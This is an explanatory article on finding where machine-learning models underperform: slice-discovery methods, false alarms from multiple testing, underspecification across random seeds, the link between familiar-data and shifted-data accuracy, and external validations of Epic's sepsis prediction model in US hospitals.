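A developer can't act on a group of photographs until someone has described the weakness it shows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for five objects, including giraffes and broccoli. They also made baseline groups by picking the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

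That gave 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers searched the test set for photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the hypotheses.

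| Source of the groups | Hypotheses that were correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 14-point gap between PlaneSpot and random errors is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. The 44 hypotheses the team could not check may also matter, since one that fits fewer than 15 photographs could describe a rare group of the kind developers most need to find.

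People often describe the same group differently. Three students described each of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot found. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%.

### Why a coherent group can mislead

Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that a group deserves more trust when its members clearly belong together. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot.

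Plumb and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Suppose the data contains 200 such photographs. The model gets 20 wrong, and the software, which looks for errors, returns exactly those 20. A reviewer sees that they all show zebras with people and that the model failed on every one, and concludes that people confuse the model. But if the model is also right on 90% of photographs of zebras without people, the people make no difference to its accuracy.

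To avoid this mistake, the developer has to collect the photographs that fit the description and that the model got right, which takes a long time by hand. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label a whole dataset by any criterion the developer writes down. In one example, a filter for toxic comments may wrongly flag remarks about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but the language model can include them. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with a written hypothesis and scores how strongly each input fits it. It counts the hypothesis as describing a weakness only if errors become steadily more common as the fit improves.

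### False alarms from searching many slices

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, show how quickly the risk of a false alarm grows as a search runs more tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸).

When software tests hundreds of slices, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose it tests 500 slices, of which 10 are weak, and each test flags a weak slice 80% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. On average, it flags 8 weak slices and about 25 sound ones, so three-quarters of its alarms are false. The developer then retests the flagged slices on an equally large set of fresh data. A sound slice that failed by chance is unlikely to fail again, so on average about 6.4 weak slices and 1.2 sound ones are still flagged, and about 84% of the remaining alarms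 are real.

This second test requires the developer to keep some data out of the search, which makes small slices harder to detect.

Checking Domino's groups on fresh data poses a further problem, because Domino uses the model's answers to decide which examples belong to a group. If it sorts the fresh data the same way, it will again group missed tumours together, whether or not they have anything else in common. The developer therefore has to choose the fresh examples using only the group's description.

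Chung and colleagues' software, Slice Finder, builds statistical control into the search. It works on data with recorded features and defines each slice by conditions such as "education = doctorate". It tries single conditions first, then pairs, and so on. For each slice it compares the model's average *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, with the average loss on all other examples. Welch's t-test checks whether chance could explain the difference:

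t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Here μ₁, σ₁² and n₁ are the mean loss, the variance of the losses and the number of examples in the slice, and μ₂, σ₂² and n₂ are the same for the rest of the data. In a very large slice, even a trivial difference will pass this test. Slice Finder therefore also requires a minimum *effect size*, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of the losses:

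effect size = √2 × (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Chung and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Slice Finder's first result, people married to a civilian spouse, covered 14,065 of about 30,000 records and had an effect size of 0.58. It also returned a slice of 67 people who each reported a capital gain of $4,386, and this slice had an effect size of 0.94.

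The simplest way to limit false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 500 slices, each would need a p-value below 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and the search would miss many real weaknesses. The developer would also need to know the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when the search can always add another condition.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing* instead. The search starts with an error budget, such as 0.05. Each test uses part of the budget and each discovery restores some of it, so the search can continue as long as it keeps finding weak slices. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test and starts with the largest slices, assuming that real weaknesses will turn up early. If they don't, little of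 the budget is left for later tests.

### Grouping X-rays by image frequency

Embeddings can hide weaknesses. Networks learn to ignore details that do not help with their task, such as noise or slight blur, so two X-rays that differ only in these details may get nearly the same embedding. If blur causes errors, a search of the embeddings may miss them.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups images without a neural network. A Fourier transform breaks each X-ray down into patterns that range from broad areas of light and dark to fine grain. The method averages the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness to produce a curve for each image, then clusters images whose curves have similar shapes. Sharpness, noise and equipment all affect the shape of the curve.

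The team trained models on X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on three other collections as well. One model detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.835 on images from the US National Institutes of Health. When the team sorted these images by age, sex or direction of view, every group had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.87. A group based on the curves had an AUC of only 0.645. The clusters in general also varied more in AUC than random groups with the same sizes and share of true cases.

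The group that scored 0.645 is hard to interpret because the team formed it by merging every cluster of fewer than 10 images. Its members have unusual curves, but not necessarily similar ones, and the team could not readily explain the low score by anything visible in the images or by who the patients were. In two of the nine comparisons on outside collections, this group scored better than average. A hospital could use the method to set aside unusual images for a doctor to read, but a developer would still not know what to fix.

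### Asking a person about language model errors

Errors in text can share a pattern that is obvious to a person but hard for software to isolate. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both errors may come from treating colder places as more northern, but the two questions have few words in common.

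In *active slice discovery*, a person says whether particular examples belong to the same slice, and the software learns from the answers. To save the person effort, it selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain. Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. With 250 answers out of a possible 12,504, the software predicted which comments belonged to a "disagree" slice with 85.8% accuracy.

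This approach can pick out groups that do not form a natural cluster, if a person can recognise them. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers. Some slices based on reactions, such as "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers, probably because such comments share few words. The experiment used predefined slices, so it measured how many answers the software needs to fill out a known slice. It did not test how often the method would lead someone to a new one.

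### Grouping the failures of AI agents by cause

An *agent* is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as editing files or visiting websites. Its failures are hard to group because the same outcome can have different causes. If a report is missing at the end of a task, the agent may have been unable to do the calculation the report required, or it may have finished it and stopped without saving the report.

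*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by cause. A language model reads the record of each failed attempt and writes down which action was wrong or missing, what condition led to it, and what would have corrected it. The software then groups similar explanations. From 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of model and software, ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. In a comparison on 961 of the failures, 264 fell under "incomplete work" in a fixed list of eight categories. ProbeAgent divided these among 163 groups, including failures where the agent planned an action but didn't carry it out.

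With so many groups for so few failures, most groups are tiny. The largest contained 15 failures, and a description based on one or two may reflect chance. ProbeAgent can check this by creating new tasks, as automated audits of simulated conversations also do. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but didn't save the result, the new task might use a database and a different file format but still require a saved result. Huang and colleagues count an error as a recurring behaviour if the agent repeats it in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

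They tested 119 explanations in this way. Of these, 20 met the standard, 26 described errors that recurred less often, and 48 described errors that did not recur in any new task. The other 25 had too few tasks to judge. So a convincing explanation can still be a poor guide to what the agent will do next time. Language models wrote the explanations and judged whether an error had recurred, so some of these verdicts may be wrong. In a small check, two people accepted 90% of the descriptions ProbeAgent had assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

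### Failures that the data does not contain

In stating the problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If they do, a large enough validation set will contain every kind of input that matters. Under distribution shift it may not, and no search of a dataset can find failures on inputs that the dataset lacks.

Spotlight's most surprising discovery depended on this kind of accident. It found that language models failed on Spanish passages in an otherwise English dataset. If the dataset's creators had removed those passages, the models would have been just as bad at Spanish, but Spotlight could not have found the failure.

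Similarly, the X-ray models scored about as well on the group with unusual curves as on the others when tested on held-out images from CheXpert, the collection used for training. The group's scores were low only on images that Halimi and colleagues brought in from elsewhere. ProbeAgent can go somewhat beyond its original data because it writes new tasks, but all of them are derived from 14 starting tasks, and its follow-up tests are designed to keep the conditions of failures it has already found.

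## Google's study of models with equal validation scores

Two models can do equally well on every group in the validation data and still behave differently elsewhere, so a search for weak slices can find nothing wrong with a model that later fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found evidence of this in every application they examined. The 40 researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same systems several times and compared the resulting models.

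### Many models with one score

A training procedure takes examples drawn from a distribution P and returns one model *f* out of the many it could produce. Its developers want the model to have a low *risk*, which is its average penalty for mistakes:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)]

Here X is an input drawn from P, Y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty. Validation data drawn from P gives an estimate of R(*f*). D'Amour and colleagues write F\* for the set of models that the procedure could return and whose risk is close to the lowest possible. They call the procedure *underspecified* if F\* contains many models. This does no harm if all of them behave alike in use. Otherwise, the developers get an arbitrary model from F\* and can't tell from its validation score whether it is a bad one.

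The eye-disease detector can illustrate this. Suppose every ill patient in the data came from a clinic whose camera prints a border on its photographs, and every healthy patient came from somewhere else. Let x₁ be +1 if a photograph shows signs of disease and −1 if not, and let x₂ be +1 if it has a border and −1 if not. In this data the two features always agree. The model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

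and raises an alarm if the score is positive. Training starts from small random weights. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, each step of ordinary training changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays where it started. Once their sum is positive, the model is right on every validation photograph.

A clinic whose camera prints no borders then uses the detector. For an ill patient there, x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, so the score is w₁ − w₂. The detector finds every ill patient if w₁ happened to start above w₂, and none if it started below. About half of all training runs would produce a detector that finds none, and a million more validation photographs from the original sources would not show which kind a run had produced.

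The same ambiguity can arise when training language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes training sets built so that every preferred answer contains an irrelevant pattern and no rejected answer does. A model can then learn to produce the pattern instead of a correct answer.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so researchers can estimate only that difference from early case counts. Infections grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20. But they peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair of values and 30% with the second.

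### How this differs from a misleading dataset

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failure, in which a misleading clue predicts the labels better than the proper evidence does. In the eye example, suppose signs of disease were visible in only 95% of the ill patients' photographs, but the border appeared in all of them. A model that used the border would then score higher in validation than one that ignored it, and choosing the model with the higher score would mean choosing the wrong one. The ink marks in skin cancer photographs cause this kind of failure, because the doctor who drew them may have used information that the photograph lacks.

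Retraining the system helps to show whether a flaw comes from a misleading dataset or an underspecified procedure. If the dataset is misleading, each new copy should have roughly the same flaw, whereas an underspecified procedure produces copies that differ. Removing a misleading clue usually lowers the held-out score, but when good and bad models have equal held-out scores, developers can require the good behaviour without losing any accuracy on familiar data.

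### Ordinary photographs

D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained each system several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the *random seed*, a number that determines things like the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran them on *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour that an average score does not check. They looked at how widely the stress-test results varied, whether held-out scores predicted them, and whether the differences were too consistent to be noise.

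For photographs, Google's researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on 300 million other images. They used two stress tests: ImageNet-C, which adds effects such as blur to the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for effects at their strongest setting.

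| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on the pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the damaged images.

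However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, and no choice of seed would have recovered most of that. The copies had similar accuracies on ObjectNet, but any two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

### Retinas and hospital records

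The medical tests were closer to real products. D'Amour and colleagues made 10 copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from the United States and India. They tested the copies on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the 287 images from this camera than on the 3,712 standard test images, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Calibration, or how closely predicted risks match how often patients are ill, was similarly good for two of the copies on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly between them on the new one.

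The third system predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three similar network designs. The models' held-out scores ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value over all thresholds.

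Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a blood test for creatinine. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine set, while patients whose doctors are worried about them have extra tests at other hours. A model can therefore predict injury partly from when staff order tests, but that timing may change or differ in another hospital. To measure how much the models relied on it, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse, and the differences in performance between them grew. Two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

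In a preliminary experiment, the team removed the time of day from the training data, and the resulting model performed the same on held-out data as the models trained with it.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of test. The simplest divides an ordinary test set into *subgroups* and compares the results, as *Gender Shades* did. They applied it to 10 copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, grouping patients by skin type. For type IV, with 798 images, accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). For the other three types they checked, it did not. If only chance were at work, four independent checks would produce at least one p-value this low about 11% of the time, so the evidence is weak, and the researchers called it exploratory.

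A test on *shifted data* measures average performance on data that differs from the training data in a known way, such as images from the new retinal camera. D'Amour and colleagues also ran this kind of test on models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them to represent the group. The team built 1,000 models that used different representatives. All performed about equally well on British people, but their performance on people outside that group varied far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

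The remaining kind of test uses *matched pairs*, inputs that differ in one respect. The team had a language model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking", and then to "a man is walking". A model without a gender stereotype about doctors should give both pairs about the same rating. The researchers repeated this for many professions and measured how closely the difference between the two ratings tracked the actual share of women in each job. Across 100 copies of the model, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all had similar accuracy on the original task.

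For each of these tests, someone first has to name the behaviour the model should have. In the eye example, someone has to think of the border before anyone can collect photographs without it. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test set. They also ran a dozen stress tests, and a copy's result on one stress test was usually a poor guide to its result on another.

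### Accuracy on the line

If equal scores can conceal such differences, is the held-out score any use as a guide to performance elsewhere? Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points often lay close to a line:

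Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data drops to about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% drops to about 88%, so the second model is still more accurate.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet and a new test set collected in the same way, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

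Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple case. Each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction and may also change their size and the distance between them. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one direction the model uses, so the random part of the shift hardly affects the model. The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to the model. A camera without borders breaks this assumption for a model that relies on borders.

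The line is compatible with most of what D'Amour and colleagues found. The models in the 2021 study ranged from poor to excellent, while the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies on ordinary images typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. A strong trend across that whole range is little help in ranking models with nearly equal scores. A developer can reasonably expect a model with 90% accuracy to do better on shifted data than one with 70%, but can't reasonably use the score to choose between models at 90.1% and 90.2%.

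### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Guessing would give 50%, so the held-out score was almost no help in predicting accuracy at the new hospital.

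Two years later, Teney, Lin and colleagues found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on new data. They took 10 networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with different seeds and training lengths. For most of the networks, longer training raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all the networks together at a single training length. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases by sampling too narrow a range of models. Inverse patterns also appeared in four of the five other datasets they tried. In these cases, a developer who picks the model with the highest held-out score will miss the one that works best on data from elsewhere.

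Wrong labels are one cause. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. When the researchers made many of the labels wrong and trained the models until they had memorised every label, the correlation became negative. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image, which makes it sensitive to changes in them. In a simpler simulation, adding more data, some of it wrongly labelled, improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data.

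### When held-out scores can be trusted

Recent work suggests that a strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on X-rays from another. The correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall. They then searched for a subset of the shifted images that made the correlation as low as possible, and found one with 55,000 of the 71,433 images (77%) on which it was −0.60.

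An average can hide a model's worse performance on a group this large if the models differ more on the remaining images. Suppose model A scores 72% on three-quarters of the patients and 60% on the rest, while model B scores 70% and 80%. B has the higher average, 72.5% against 69%, but is worse for three-quarters of the patients.

The researchers searched for a subset that would give this result, so some of the effect could be an accident of the search. To guard against this, they chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The result also held when the two sets used different families of network, though its strength changed. On randomly chosen images, the correlation stayed positive. The subsets varied in size, and in a test on sketches of objects, the largest one with a clearly negative correlation covered only 6% of the images. It was often hard to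 say what a subset's images had in common, so a developer might know that a weakness exists without being able to describe it.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shifted test reveals that a model relies on a misleading clue. Under those conditions, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this relationship, which suggests that these benchmarks do not change the clues enough to expose the problem.

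Testing a model on one shifted dataset is also a poor substitute for testing it on several. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model, OPT 30B, was 96.1% accurate on familiar data and 86.0% on one outside test set, but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then checked whether a model that scored higher on one outside set than its accuracy on familiar data predicted would also do so on the others. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it scored lower than predicted, with no consistent pattern across models.

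Differences between seeds may be smaller in larger models, but they don't disappear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models' predictions agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Repeating full training runs is expensive. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 runs for such research, but the largest models have 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

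*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which a model's good performance carries over to new data. Suppose the right answer depends on only a few features of the input, and the trained model also uses only a few. With enough training data, the model will work on new data if those features, taken together, are distributed as they were before, even if everything else about the data changes. For the eye detector, a new camera does no harm if the model uses only the signs of disease and these remain as common and as visible as before. If the model also uses the border, the guarantee no longer applies. To rely on this result, a developer has to know which features the model uses, and the validation score doesn't show this, because it is the same for both versions of the eye detector.

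## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

The kidney models in Google's study based their predictions partly on when staff had ordered blood tests. Epic's sepsis warning model seems to have had a similar weakness, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it before independent researchers published tests of it.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in a US hospital have it. Prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save patients, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It offered these customers a sepsis model that uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

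Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, so an order for antibiotics can change the score.

### The Michigan study

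Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had a licence for the model, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients and published the results in 2021. This was an *external validation*, a test of a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The team measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

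The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's suggested range. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 843 of these involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff who assessed each patient only at the first alert would have seen about eight patients for every case of sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

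An alert is most useful for a patient whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics within three hours of its onset. It missed 1,709 others with sepsis, of whom 60% got antibiotics in time and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients who did not get antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

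The argument about the threshold explains only some of the results. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it did miss. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC. The 183 patients might have benefited, but they were only one in 38 of those the model flagged. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

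### Which patients count as having sepsis

Epic developed the model using hospital stays billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. According to Singh, the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians miss some cases.

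Billing codes also make the model's alerts look more accurate if they count more patients as septic. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, used such codes to test the model on 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals. They measured an AUC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a positive predictive value of 44%. But by these codes, 18% of the stays involved sepsis. If sepsis had been as rare as in the Michigan study, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a positive predictive value of about 20%.

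The measured accuracy of the same scores can vary with the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from Epic's second version with three official definitions, using 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition US hospitals use for quality reports (2,366 cases), 0.89 with Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research (5,832 cases), and 0.85 with a definition for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). Epic had trained the second version to predict Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as organ damage in patients with a suspected infection.

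### Scores given after treatment has begun

Doctors often order tests or treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen, and doctors often order the test when they suspect sepsis. A high score after any of these orders may only reflect the doctor's existing suspicion.

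Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and moved the cut-off earlier. They used a threshold of 6 throughout.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

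The Epic sepsis model performed better than Epic had reported when all its scores were counted, but no better than guessing when only the scores from before staff acted were counted.

Some of this drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. To estimate how much, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing about what clinicians had ordered. When the cut-off moved from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the simple model's AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So missing information probably explains a good part of the drop, and reliance on clinicians' actions explains some of the rest.

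Alerts also came late in two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits there, again with the first version. The software alerted staff in 41.5% of the visits with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The positive predictive value was 31.4% when sepsis at any point in the stay counted as a correct alert, and 7.6% when the sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert.

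### Differences between hospitals

Hospitals that use the same definition and cut-off can still get different results. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The study compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. The model might therefore be least reliable at hospitals with many such patients, where warnings may be needed most.

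Results can also go out of date within one hospital. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because of cancelled operations.

A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined external tests published up to August 2025 and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of these tests used its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally.

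### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses *gradient-boosted trees*, a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, which came from Epic.

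Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the systems, they set the threshold in each so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
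| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The second version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

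The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The AUC also doesn't show where alerts are most often correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a complete blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model's scores for patients without a blood count are unreliable in that hour, so the team followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. A threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore detects only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

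The alerts may also have influenced the results. Staff could see them, and an alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 treats those orders as signs of infection, so an alert could help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably since the switch to the second version, which makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so this comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts.

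### Judging stays or judging scores

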